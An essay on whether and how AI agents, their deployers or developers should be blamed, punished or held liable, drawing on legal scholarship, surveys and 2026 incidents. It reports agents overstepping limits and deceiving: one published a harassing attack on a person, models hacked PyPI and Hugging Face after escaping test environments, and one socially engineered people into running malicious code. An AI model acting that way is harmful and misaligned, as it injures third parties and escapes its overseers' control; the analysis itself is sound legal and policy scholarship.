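MJ Rathbun caused harm when it published its attack on Scott Shambaugh. If a platform had a rule to close any account used for harassment, the agent would also have been accountable under that rule, and the platform would only have had to establish what the account did. Courts do much the same when they arrest a ship for damage it has done. Calling MJ Rathbun blameworthy is a much stronger claim, because it implies that the agent wronged Shambaugh and that he would be right to resent the agent itself,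 not just whoever set it running.

### What blame requires

We normally blame someone only if they understood what they were doing, had control over it, and acted with what lawyers call a guilty mind. Usually that means they intended the harm, knew it would happen, or knowingly took a serious and unjustified risk (recklessness). Some philosophers add that these states of mind must be conscious.

Abbott and Sarch (2019), in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, sketch how a court could look for a guilty mind in an AI without deciding whether the AI is conscious. On their account, an AI intends an outcome if it steers towards it, watching for obstacles and adjusting its conduct to make the outcome more likely. It knows a fact if it affirms the fact when asked, acts as though it is true, and revises its plans on learning that it is false.

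The break-ins during Anthropic's security tests show how these ideas might apply. Claude Mythos 5 worked persistently to get its malicious code onto PyPI, so in this functional sense it intended to publish the code. It is harder to say whether it knew that PyPI was real, because it mostly ignored the evidence, though separate copies of the model recognised it. Recklessness may fit better, because a person would need a good reason to continue even if the chance of breaking into a stranger's database was only 5%, as the model once estimated.

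There is also some evidence that Claude Opus 4.7 can control its behavior, since it refrained when it read a forceful prohibition. Such control may not satisfy criminal law, which normally requires a voluntary act. Abbott and Sarch cite one account on which only movements guided by conscious mental representations count as voluntary.

Understanding is the hardest condition to assess. Danaher doubted that robots would have moral faculties or be sensitive to moral reasons, citing chess programs and facial-recognition software, which work nothing like human minds. The case is less clear for language models, which can explain why breaking into a company is wrong. But when a model recites a rule after breaking it, as Opus 4.7 did under questioning, that is weak evidence that it understood why the rule matters.

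Abbott and Sarch avoid this problem by using a legal standard of culpability that is less demanding than moral blame. Under this standard, people are culpable when their conduct shows too little regard for legally protected interests, whatever they privately feel. A company shows too little regard if it learns that its waste is seeping into a town's drinking water and changes nothing. An AI could show the same disregard if it was able to take people's interests into account and acted as if those interests hardly mattered. A court could apply this standard to a language-model agent today, but the verdict wouldn't establish whether the agent was morally to blame.

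### What each justification of punishment needs

Whether an agent's blameworthiness matters depends on why someone wants to punish it.

| Justification | What the target must be like | Does a current AI agent fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Retribution | Blameworthy, and able to suffer a loss | Doubtful on both counts |
| Deterring the agent | Able to foresee the sanction, with a goal it would obstruct | Some agents, in some settings |
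| Deterring others | Visible to people who have something to lose | Yes |
| Incapacitation | Dependent on something that others can take away | Yes, unless copies survive elsewhere |
| Rehabilitation | Able to change, and perhaps to see that it did wrong | It can change, but may not see why |
| Condemnation | Connected to a wrong that the public recognises | Yes, if the message is for the public |

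Only retribution treats desert as a reason to punish. Abbott and Sarch imagine a murderer who killed decades ago and is now too infirm to offend again. If the state punished this person in complete secrecy, it would prevent no crime and reassure nobody, so only retribution could justify it. The equivalent for an AI agent would be to delete it secretly once it was no longer dangerous. That would seem to achieve nothing unless the agent was both blameworthy and worse off for being deleted.

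Desert also limits punishment that has other aims, such as deterrence. Executing jaywalkers might save lives by discouraging dangerous crossings, but it would still be unjust. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham thought it pointless to punish children or the insane because threats can't deter them. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart answered that punishing them might still make other people more law-abiding. Hart's point also applies to an AI agent that is indifferent to its own deletion, since deleting it could make the owners of other agents more careful. We spare young children mainly because they are not to blame, and it is unclear whether an AI agent deserves the same protection.

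Condemnation can also work without the agent's understanding, because a conviction shows victims that the state takes their rights seriously. But other people may wrongly conclude from it that the machine is a responsible member of society on a par with a person.

### A case for punishing AI, and its authors' reasons for rejecting it

Abbott and Sarch focus on "hard AI crimes", in which no human is criminally to blame. In their main example, a program buys class materials for new Harvard students. It learns from online discussions of engineering projects to order radioactive material, which kills several students. Its programmers and users took reasonable care, so nobody can be convicted under existing criminal law.

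They would allow punishment only if it brings real benefits, stays within limits such as what the offender deserves, and is better than the alternatives. They find some benefits. Writing in 2019, they thought the threat of punishment would not deter AI systems themselves but would deter their developers, owners and users, who could lose a valuable system. Victims might also feel vindicated.

The obvious objection to punishing an AI agent is that a machine can't have a guilty mind. The law deals with the same objection to punishing corporations by attributing an employee's state of mind to the company when the employee was doing their job and acting for the company's benefit. A court could similarly attribute a developer's state of mind to an AI. This doesn't help with hard AI crimes, where no human has a guilty mind to attribute. For those, legislators would have to create offences that require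 no guilty mind, or courts would have to look for a guilty mind in the machine's own behaviour.

It is also unclear whether something that feels nothing can be punished. Hart's definition of punishment requires pain or other consequences "normally considered unpleasant", but Abbott and Sarch point out that the person punished need not find them unpleasant. The Norwegian mass murderer Anders Breivik wanted to go to prison for political reasons, but imprisoning him was still punishment. Abbott and Sarch also consider whether an AI could have interests without having feelings. The philosopher Philippa Foot argued that things can be good or bad for a plant because of how it lives and functions, and an AI has functions too. Joel Feinberg replied to this kind of view that real interests require at least rudimentary cognition. Abbott and Sarch leave the question open, but suggest that a court might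 be able to convict an AI without being able to punish it.

Punishing an AI could hurt an innocent owner, but fining a company also hurts its shareholders, and jailing a parent hurts the children. Abbott and Sarch therefore conclude that neither the need for punishment to be deserved nor the need for a guilty mind rules out punishing AI.

They reject punishing AI agents because new offences for careless development, duties for a designated human, and wider civil liability could bring most of the same benefits with less disruption. To punish an AI agent, courts would need difficult expert evidence about what the program intended, and legislators would have to make AI systems legal persons. Even if these persons began with only duties, they might gradually acquire rights, as corporations have. People might also trust a machine too much if the state treated it as responsible.

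Abbott and Sarch put forward ways to punish AI but advise against using them. Much of their article builds a case for punishment that it finally rejects, so a short citation can make them sound like advocates. Wilson, for example, lists them among scholars who have put forward ways to "punish" AI.

Evidence since 2019 shows that at least some AI agents respond to consequences. The strongest models in ALIGN cooperated when a good reputation was valuable and stopped when it wasn't. This adds a benefit of punishment that Abbott and Sarch didn't expect, but it hardly affects their conclusion, because a marketplace can fine an agent or lower its rating without convicting it of a crime. Their conclusion would be easier to challenge if hard AI crimes became common. They had seen no evidence of this, but accepted that the balance might change.

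### The public wish to punish AI

Many people want to punish AI even though they doubt that punishment would work. *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (Lima, Cha and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 3,315 people in its main study and 244 in a replication with a demographically representative sample. Each person in the main study read about a harmful act in medicine or war by an AI program, a robot or a human, acting either under supervision or fully autonomously. The table gives average answers on a scale from 0 to 3.

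| | AI program or robot | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible for the harm | 1.48 | 2.34 |
| Should face punishment | 1.42 | 2.41 |
| Aware of the act | 0.54 | 1.92 |

People who read about a machine also answered questions on a scale from −2 to 2. On average, they doubted that punishment would deter it (−0.75) or achieve retribution (−0.89), though they thought it could learn from its mistakes (0.55). They opposed letting machines hold assets (−0.96) or have physical independence (−0.55). Lima and colleagues regard these as preconditions for civil and criminal liability.

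People may be less inconsistent than the averages suggest. Respondents who expected deterrence to work tended to want more punishment (a correlation of 0.34). The survey asked about deterring the machine, not its makers, and Lima and colleagues note that some respondents may have wanted punishment to deter the makers. They also suggest that people may want to punish the machine because they hope to reform it, but their data count against this, since the correlation between that hope and the wish to punish was −0.02.

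Respondents also wanted to punish the people and companies behind the machine, so they weren't treating the machine as a substitute. A significant number assigned the machine no punishment. The survey used short fictional cases and predates today's language-model agents, which talk fluently and may seem more aware of what they do. Respondents assigned more punishment to machines they considered more aware, so the wish to punish could be stronger now.

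It is less clear what would satisfy that wish. Ungless, Horne and Ross (2025) review the research in *Till I can get my satisfaction* and warn of a "satisfaction gap" between what the law does after an AI causes harm and what victims expect. They cite the legal scholar Christina Mulligan, who argues that people harmed by a robot can't simply choose to be satisfied by seeing somebody else punished. This is a problem for proposals to punish a designated human in the AI's place.

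Punishing the AI itself might not satisfy victims either. Ungless and colleagues observe that destroying a self-driving car feels more like punishment than deleting a copy of software. It may also be unclear which copy or version is the accused. In one experiment they describe, people gave up some of their own money to reduce a computer's share after it had treated them unfairly, and later recognised that money meant nothing to it. Victims might demand an agent's deletion and then find little satisfaction in it. Ungless and colleagues call for experiments that vary the seriousness of the harm, because people may want something different after a death than after an insulting message.

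### The retribution gap

Danaher gives a more general reason to expect dissatisfaction. When people suffer harm, they look for a culprit who deserves punishment. As robots do more, they will cause more harm, but often neither the robot nor its makers will deserve the blame. The result is a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish someone but nobody deserves it.

The psychological part of the argument draws on experiments in which people pay to punish those who break a group's norms. People also tend to match punishments to the offender's blame, even when they say they favour deterrence. An AI agent's makers may escape blame because a learning system can behave in ways they neither intended nor foresaw. Even if they are partly to blame, the blame may be divided among so many programmers that nobody's share comes close to matching the harm. An insurance fund could compensate the victims,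 but it wouldn't give people anyone to blame.

A strict retributivist might say there is no gap, because nobody who deserves punishment has escaped it. Danaher accepts this as an account of what retributive justice requires, but expects people's unmet wish to punish someone to cause trouble anyway. They may punish a scapegoat, or lose faith in the law and take revenge themselves. Manufacturers could also avoid blame by designing robots that attract it. In one study, people held a delivery robot more responsible when it acted more autonomously, and less responsible when it explained what it was doing. Danaher also sees an opportunity for reformers who want criminal justice to focus on reducing harm.

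Kraaijeveld (2020), in *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)*, questions whether we should trust the retributive intuitions behind the gap. If those intuitions are unreliable, it may be better to teach people to control them than to find something to punish. The survey by Lima and colleagues suggests that the gap is real but perhaps less of a problem than Danaher feared, since people were less inclined to punish machines than humans and were willing to spread punishment among several parties. Spreading punishment is risky, though, because some of those parties may have done nothing wrong.

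### If an AI system could be harmed

Nerantzi and Sartor can recommend sanctions purely for deterrence because they assume that AI agents have no moral rights. A long-standing objection to punishing people only to influence others is that it treats them as mere tools. Abbott and Sarch note that matters would be different if AI systems were conscious, could feel pleasure and pain, or had other morally important interests. They compare such systems to animals, since it would be unfair to make an animal suffer extremely just to deter others. If AI agents had such interests, anyone imposing a sanction would have to justify it to the agent as well as to the public.

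This would rule out some sanctions that make sense in Becker's theory of deterrence. In that theory, heavy penalties can make up for rare detection, but the few agents that regulators caught would then suffer for the many they missed. If a court couldn't tell which copy of a model had broken the law, sanctioning every copy would be collective punishment of beings that might be innocent.

The ability to suffer would not be enough to make an AI capable of deserving punishment. A dog can feel pain without being morally to blame for biting someone, and an AI might likewise have interests but no grasp of right and wrong. Evidence that AI agents can be harmed would therefore make punishing them harder to justify, unless they also met the conditions for blame. Taking a dangerous tool away from an agent would be easier to justify, provided that the agent suffered no more than public safety required.

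## Who answers for the harm: the agent, its deployer or its developer?

Someone whose files an AI agent has deleted usually wants compensation. A court can award it without deciding whether the agent deserves blame, but there must be a person or company to collect it from. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, quotes Aaron Rieke, a former official of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC): "The lawyers aren't coming for the model; they're coming for your company." Existing law often lets a victim's lawyers do this, but it works less well when nobody was careless, when the victim can't find whoever was responsible, or when that party has no money.

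### Tools, products and employees

An AI agent is not an "agent" in the legal sense. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) explains that the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for wrong information its website chatbot had given a customer about bereavement fares. It rejected Air Canada's argument that the chatbot was in effect a separate entity, responsible for its own answers. Similarly, under a law in force in nearly every American state, an order placed by software can bind a company to a contract even if no human there saw it.

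Negligence is one of three kinds of claim that usually follow an accident. The victim must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions, and thereby caused a legally recognised injury. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, for example, people asked whether the company had isolated its training environment properly, watched the agents closely enough and acted quickly once it knew.

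In a product liability claim, the maker pays because its product was defective or came without adequate warnings. For some defects the victim doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. American courts are still deciding when software counts as a product, but in 2025 a federal court in Florida let such claims go ahead against the chatbot company Character Technologies.

Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for wrongs that an employee commits on the job, even if the employer chose and supervised that employee well. Treating AI agents as tools instead of employees can therefore help companies when there is an accident, because the owner of a tool generally pays only for the owner's own carelessness. Dickinson Wright thinks that treating agents as tools is bad for companies, because a company can't claim that a tool was pursuing purposes of its own. This is right about contracts and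 advice to customers.

Suppose a deployer picks a well-tested agent, limits its access and checks its logs, but the agent still wipes a stranger's server. A negligence claim against the deployer would probably fail. If courts extended vicarious liability to software, the deployer would have to pay whenever the agent did something that would have been careless in a human employee. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a California court let a job applicant argue that a company selling AI hiring software was the employer's agent. The vendor could be held liable under that argument, but the legal agent in the case is the vendor, not its program.

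### Who could have prevented the harm most cheaply?

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. That party then has a reason to take precautions that cost less than the harm they prevent. Under this rule, if a clinic can stop an agent from deleting patient records by changing one setting, and the developer would have to retrain the model to prevent it, the clinic should pay when the agent deletes records.

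Often both the developer and the deployer can reduce the risk. Suppose an agent at a clinic has a 5% chance each year of destroying records, which would cost the patients 100,000 in total. The developer could improve the model for 200 per clinic, and the clinic could restrict the agent's access for 500. Each precaution lowers the risk by two percentage points, so the two together lower it to 1%.

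| Who pays for the harm | Precautions worth taking for whoever pays | Cost of precautions | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody but the patients | None | 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| The clinic | The clinic's | 500 | 3,000 | 3,500 |
| The developer | The developer's | 200 | 3,000 | 3,200 |
| Half each | Both | 700 | 1,000 | 1,700 |

Splitting the loss equally works best here because each precaution reduces expected harm by 2,000, and half of that is still more than either precaution costs. If the clinic's precaution cost 1,200, the clinic would skip it under an equal split because taking it would save the clinic only 1,000, even though the patients and the two companies together would be better off if it were taken. A negligence rule solves this problem by making a party that skipped a worthwhile precaution pay for the whole loss. If the developer was careful and the clinic was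 not, the clinic would expect to pay 3,000, so it would rather spend the 1,200. But if both were careful, the patients would bear the remaining risk, unless product liability shifted it to the developer.

In TechRadar's *‘Calling an AI agent “rogue” is a dangerous way of deflecting blame’* (2026), Bernard Montel of the security company Tenable suggests that the developer should answer for the model's basic safety and ability to follow instructions, and the deployer for the permissions and environment it gives the agent. A company that let an agent write to its live database would therefore be liable for the damage, unless the model had failed to respect a limit that its vendor had promised. Tenable sells security products, so Montel has an interest in deployers worrying about permissions, but his division broadly matches what each side can control.

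Holding responsible whoever was best placed to prevent the harm would suit tests in which the deployer removes the developer's safeguards. Mondaq's *Three Disclosures, Three Different Unintended Failures (OpenAI, Anthropic, And Now AISI)* describes an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute gave an agent internet access and turned off the model provider's filters against hacking to measure what the agent could do. The agent researched a volunteer who maintained an open-source project, invented accounts to fake support, and sent real people messages meant to get them to run malicious code. The institute was better placed than the model's developer to prevent this.

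Contracts can change who pays. Dickinson Wright reports that one large AI provider's updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. In the clinic example, such a term would move the parties from the last row of the table to the second. A well-informed clinic could in theory offer the developer 200 to make the improvement, which would save the clinic 2,000. But a small customer rarely negotiates standard terms and may not know about the flaw. The patients never signed the contract, so they could still sue the developer, which might then try to recover the money from the clinic.

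### When nobody could have predicted the act

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn undermine the usual grounds for holding people responsible. We normally blame an operator or manufacturer only if they had some control over the machine and could have known what it would do. If a machine changes its behaviour through experience, they may be unable to control or predict it. Matthias concluded that society must either stop using such machines or accept that nobody can justly be held responsible for some of the harm they do.

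One reply is that people can be responsible for using something they know to be unpredictable. A tiger's keeper generally has to pay for an attack, even if nobody could have predicted when the tiger would escape. Negligence law also usually requires only that the defendant could have foreseen the general kind of harm, not each step that led to it. OpenAI may not have expected its agents to target Hugging Face, but it was testing them on hacking, so the possibility that they would hack something was not remote.

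In *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026), the attorney Elimu Kajunju argues that only the first company to have an agentic hack could say it didn't know its agents might behave this way. *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* (Hawthorne, 2026) notes that leaders of AI companies have said even the most sophisticated safeguards may not stop agents from taking unauthorised actions that hurt third parties. Such warnings help a victim show that the harm was foreseeable. They may also help the defendant, who can say that no reasonable precaution would have prevented the harm. If a court accepts that argument, the victim could lose a negligence claim but still win under a rule that doesn't depend on fault.

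Deven Desai and Mark Riedl are more optimistic in *Responsible AI Agents* (2025). They argue that humans remain responsible for AI agents, that agents should not become legal persons, and that the ways programs interact already provide means of keeping agents in check. A travel site, for instance, could require the user's confirmation before an agent buys a ticket. The events of 2026 weaken their argument about control, because the agents that reached Hugging Face exploited software flaws instead of using the interfaces provided. Their legal argument is stronger, because a company decided to run those agents, profits from its models, and can pay for a good deal of damage.

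Matthias's argument is more convincing about blame than about compensation. A no-fault rule can make a careful company pay, but the company still hasn't done anything that deserves condemnation, so Danaher's retribution gap remains.

### Long chains, missing people and empty pockets

Responsibility is harder to establish when an agent acts through other people's systems. According to Mondaq's *OpenAI's Second Agent Incident Expands The Conversation*, the agent that attacked Hugging Face first went through a connection that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had left exposed. It accessed four accounts on four outside services, using one to relay its traffic and another to store data. Hugging Face could see an intruder but not who had sent it. A court might also ask whether the Modal customer had been careless. Where the law allows it, a victim can collect full damages from any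 one of several wrongdoers and leave them to divide the cost. The victim doesn't have to work out each wrongdoer's share, but still has to find at least one of them.

Keith's panelists mentioned two other difficult cases. In one, a user deliberately directs an agent to do something illegal, which makes the developer look less responsible. In the other, several people modify an open model before it causes harm. The original developer may no longer be able to correct it, and the last person to change it may be anonymous. Thin identity, which links an agent's acts to a person or company, is meant to solve the anonymity problem, but the MJ Rathbun case shows how easily an operator can run an agent without it.

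Even a known deployer may be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay what a court awards. If a student with savings of 5,000 runs an agent that could cause 1 million in damage, a court can take only the 5,000. The student has little financial reason to spend more than that on safety, however likely the accident. Calabresi's principle needs qualifying because the person best placed to prevent a harm may be unable to pay for it. Making the developer liable as well gives the victim a defendant with money and the developer a reason to be careful about what it lets unknown users do.

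Compulsory insurance is another option. Keith's panel discussed copying the Price-Anderson Act's insurance and liability scheme for American nuclear power plants. Experts on the panel warned that AI risks change too fast to price easily and that different companies' systems may share the same weaknesses. An insurer can cover thousands of unrelated house fires each year, but one flaw in a popular model could bring thousands of claims in a week.

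### Blame for the nearest human

The law may also hold the wrong person responsible. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She argued that an operator who had little control over the system can still absorb the blame, protecting the reputation of the technology and its makers.

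One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots made errors they did not recover from. Much of the blame fell on them. Elish pointed out that automation had left pilots with little practice at flying by hand, then returned control to them at an especially difficult moment.

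A similar pattern could develop around AI agents. Chris Painter, president of the testing organisation METR, warns that agents often act too quickly and too much for humans to supervise them in detail (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). Suppose an employee has to approve 2,000 of an agent's actions in an eight-hour day, which leaves about 14 seconds for each. If one of those actions proves disastrous, the company can produce a record showing that the employee approved it.

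Montel says that accountability "always lands on the human administrators" who set an agent's permissions. That is fair if they chose the permissions freely and understood the risks, but a junior administrator may have been following a manager's orders to get the agent running by Monday. Before blaming the administrator, a court or employer could ask whether that person had the time, information and authority to stop the agent. If not, the easiest way to prevent a repeat is probably to change a decision made higher up.

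### Does punishing the agent let people off?

Many companies and journalists describe agents that break into systems as "rogue". Montel objects that the word makes an engineering failure sound like a rebellion and gives vendors a scapegoat. Experts disagree about whether the word fits the Hugging Face case. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, says that the agent did what it was asked to do, by cheating (*Scientific American*, cited in Evoke Security's *Rogue Agents*). Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, calls the agent rogue because solving the task turned into something clearly unintended.

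Both descriptions leave the company with something to explain. Either the training was at fault for encouraging what the agent did, or the barriers around the agent failed to stop something nobody intended. Alston & Bird (2026) likewise use "rogue" for an agent that may simply be pursuing its assigned goal by methods it had no authority to use. The word becomes a problem when people use it as a reason to stop investigating.

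Under employment law, more than one party can be responsible for the same act. If a delivery driver speeds and hits a cyclist, the cyclist can sue both the driver and the employer. The driver may also lose their licence and job, but that doesn't cancel what the employer owes. Similarly, a marketplace could suspend an agent while a court made the agent's deployer pay.

The danger lies in the details of the sanction.

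| Sanction on the agent | It adds to human liability if | It replaces human liability if |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension or ban | Victims can still sue the people behind the agent | The authorities treat the ban as closing the case |
| Fine from a fund the agent uses | The deployer owes whatever the fund can't cover | Victims can collect only what is in the fund |
| Deletion | Investigators copy the logs and files first | It destroys the evidence of what humans did |
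| Bad rating | The record also names the deployer | The deployer can abandon the agent's name and keep a clean one |

Limiting victims' compensation to the money in an agent's fund can remove most of a deployer's reason to be careful. Suppose a precaution costing 1,000 would eliminate a 20% chance of 10,000 in harm. A fully liable deployer would spend the 1,000 to reduce its expected liability by 2,000. If victims could collect only the 400 in the agent's fund, the reduction would be just 80, and the deployer would skip the precaution. Algorithmic corporations could pose the same risk because their owners would have limited liability.

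Deleting an agent can also protect the people responsible for it from blame. When MJ Rathbun's operator deleted the agent, this probably destroyed much of the evidence about who had written which instructions. OpenAI instead deactivated and encrypted one of the models involved in the Hugging Face attack, and restricted researchers' access to it. Like deletion, this stopped the model from doing further harm, but it kept the model available for examination.

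When no human can be held responsible for the harm an agent causes, sanctioning the agent can't help anyone escape liability. A ban may still protect future victims. The risk is that lawmakers will see such bans working and stop trying to identify the agents' operators.

### The law in December 2026

The United States has no federal statute on liability for AI agents, so prosecutors and victims must rely on older laws. The main one for hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing in September that the reports on the summer's events would read like an indictment with the defendant's confession attached if "OpenAI employee" replaced "AI agent" in them.

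That substitution changes the legal result, because the CFAA requires intent. Johnson explains that prosecutors must prove the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised, and no human at OpenAI or Anthropic told an agent to break into a stranger's system. Leonard Bailey, a former head of a cybersecurity unit at the Department of Justice, would not rely on a CFAA charge as the statute stands. Kajunju thinks that repeated incidents make a company's conduct at least "knowing". But a company can know that agents sometimes escape without knowing that one is inside Hugging Face at this moment, so recklessness describes its state of mind better.

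On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill that would lower the standard for liability. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, operators would come under parts of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act if they knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage or loss. Developers would face criminal and civil liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. The federal and state attorneys general could also go to court to stop operators and developers from committing hacking offences. Murphy said that heads of companies could go to prison.

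The bill would punish people and companies, not agents, but it is less clear whose recklessness would count. MeriTalk's summary describes the agent as acting recklessly, while in the op-ed quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, Hawley speaks of users who deploy agents "in a reckless way". A court could judge an operator's recklessness under ordinary criminal law, but to judge an agent's, it would need something like Abbott and Sarch's functional test for a machine's state of mind.

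The rule for developers would fit the Hugging Face attack fairly well. OpenAI had reason to know that its models could hack, since it was testing them for that, so a case would depend on whether its safeguards were reasonable. Under the "had reason to know" standard, developers also couldn't escape liability by never testing for dangerous abilities. But prosecutors could convict people who hadn't known of the danger, which is unusual for a serious crime. Participants in Keith's panel warned against inferring a developer's criminal intent just because its agent had broken the law. The bill wouldn't apply to MJ Rathbun's operator, because it covers hacking and not defamation or harassment.

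The bill has not passed, and it will have to start again if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November and seem eager to oversee AI companies. That may help a liability bill, since Hawley's position is at odds with much of the Republican party, but President Trump has repeatedly rejected further AI regulation. A rival bill, the AI LEAD Act, which Hawley and the Democratic senator Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, 2025). Another, Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability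 proposal*, 2026).

Plaintiffs have gone to court without waiting for Congress, and Dickinson Wright describes two suits against OpenAI. The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology is suing under California's computer-access and unfair-competition laws, and says that OpenAI can't avoid the consequences by claiming that "an AI did it". OpenAI responded that it published a technical report, slowed its development work and held back a model that fell short of its safety standards. Florida's attorney general has sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, and wants a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards approved by a third party.

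California also has a law, AB 316, in force since January 2026, that stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law doesn't make these defendants automatically liable. They can still argue that they didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was at fault. A victim who sues for negligence still has to prove it.

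The European Union's new Product Liability Directive goes further in some ways. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly covers software, including AI. A manufacturer is liable for a defect even if it was careful, and a company that substantially modifies a product can become liable as its manufacturer. But only individuals can claim, and only for certain losses, such as injury, damage to property not used solely for work, and the destruction of personal data files. Hugging Face could not use the directive to recover the cost of an attack on its servers, nor could Shambaugh use it for damage to his reputation. Free and open-source software is also exempt when its makers supply it outside commercial activity. The European Commission has dropped a companion proposal that would have made negligence claims over AI easier to prove.

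### How little the public learns about an incident

All of these claims depend on evidence, and the companies hold most of it. Hugging Face found the intruder and reported it to the FBI, but OpenAI learned that the intruder was its agent only when it checked its own logs, about ten days after the agent escaped. An operator with worse logs might never have made the connection. Rutherford (2026), in *OpenAI Breach Puts Every AI Agent Deployer on Notice*, reports more than 17,600 automated attacks before Hugging Face cut off the agent's access.

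Manifold Security, which sells security for AI systems, has compiled a list of 59 publicly reported incidents between July 2025 and September 2026 in which agents did harmful things their operators hadn't intended. According to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, the median time from the agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days. Only 24% of the incidents came with a full account of the root cause, and only 12% with the exact model and version. Manifold found that companies had not fully revealed 92% of the core details, which include system prompts and reasoning settings. The list leaves out incidents that nobody made public, so even less is probably known about the typical incident.

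Missing incident details weaken some remedies more than others. A victim suing under strict liability might need to know only which company ran the agent and what the agent did. To prove negligence, the victim also needs to know the root cause, in order to show which precaution the company neglected. A reputation system needs the most information if it ties records to configurations. Because the exact model and version are known in only 12% of incidents, such a system could seldom assign a bad record to the right configuration. For now, the evidence supports holding companies liable much better than it supports sanctioning particular agents.

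Liability can also discourage companies from providing evidence. If a candid report reads like a confession, as Ohm suggested, a company's lawyers will want it to disclose less. A duty to report would reduce this problem by taking away the choice. California requires large AI developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, and New York will require reports within 72 hours from January 2027. But California's definition is narrow. A loss of control counts if it causes death or injury, so a break-in that hurts nobody must qualify on another ground, such as the model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe. The reports also go to officials, so the victim may never see them.

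A broader federal proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading AI companies to report incidents and to shut down or slow dangerous models, with penalties of up to $20 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*. More than 120 organisations, including Nvidia and Cisco, are also developing a framework under which members would disclose certain incidents and preserve detailed records, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). Preserving records may matter more than disclosing incidents quickly, because a court can order a company to hand over a log only if the log still exists.

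The European directive lets a court order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence if a claimant presents a plausible case. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. A similar rule for agents could let a court presume that a deployer was careless if it had kept no logs. Keeping logs would then be the easiest way for a careful deployer to defend itself.

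## Is preventing misbehaviour better than punishing it?

Courts award damages after an accident, but a deployer can act beforehand by limiting what an agent may do, monitoring its work, or choosing a model that refuses illegal tasks. Prevention is clearly better when harm spreads quickly or cannot be undone. It is less effective when nobody can say in advance what the agent should avoid, and broad restrictions keep out useful agents along with harmful ones. Penalties are still useful in those cases, and they can also give deployers a reason to prevent harm.

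### The case for acting first

Hu and colleagues would govern agents through built-in constraints, then monitoring, then automatic intervention when an agent departs from its declared behaviour. They would not punish agents at all, unlike societies, which govern people through trust, then reputation, then punishment.

The case for prevention rests partly on the argument that agents lack a stable identity. It also rests on the arguments that punishment can't deter, incapacitate or reform an agent, and that retribution makes no sense if the agent can't suffer. The claim about deterrence is too strong, since the best models in ALIGN responded to future consequences that they could read about before each choice.

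Hu and colleagues also think that rating agents can do harm. Users may trust a highly rated agent with more than they should, and the score may shift blame away from the operator. Lawmakers who see a working rating system may feel less pressure to require real safeguards. But prevention could reduce that pressure too, because a company can advertise monitoring that catches very little.

Monitoring also raises privacy questions. Hu and colleagues answer that agents have no relevant privacy interests, and that monitors would check an agent's compliance without examining the content of its dealings with people. That separation may be hard to maintain, because anyone who closely monitors an agent that handles someone's email and medical bills will probably learn a lot about that person.

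### Agents that obey without a threat

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes building restraint into the agent itself. It compares two kinds of agent that are loyal to their principals. An "AI henchman" breaks the law whenever it expects this to benefit its principal, after allowing for the risk of getting caught. A law-following AI refuses illegal orders and refuses to use illegal means to carry out lawful ones.

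Suppose a user asks an agent to get a business loan, and a false statement about the firm's income would secure it. The henchman estimates how likely the lender is to check. The law-following agent leaves the false statement out, even if the lender never checks. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the henchman to the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes's "bad man", who cares only about the material consequences of breaking the law. The law-following agent behaves like someone who accepts the law as a guide to conduct, whatever its mental state.

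This approach resembles Nerantzi and Sartor's *machina legalis*, which treats legal rules as commands. Many earlier legal scholars assumed that programmers would have to translate each law into code. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that language models can already read statutes and court decisions, and expect future agents to track changes in the law and consult lawyers in hard cases. They would have the law impose duties on agents without giving them rights. Where an offence requires a guilty mind, courts could instead ask whether a reasonable person with the agent's information and abilities would have expected the harm.

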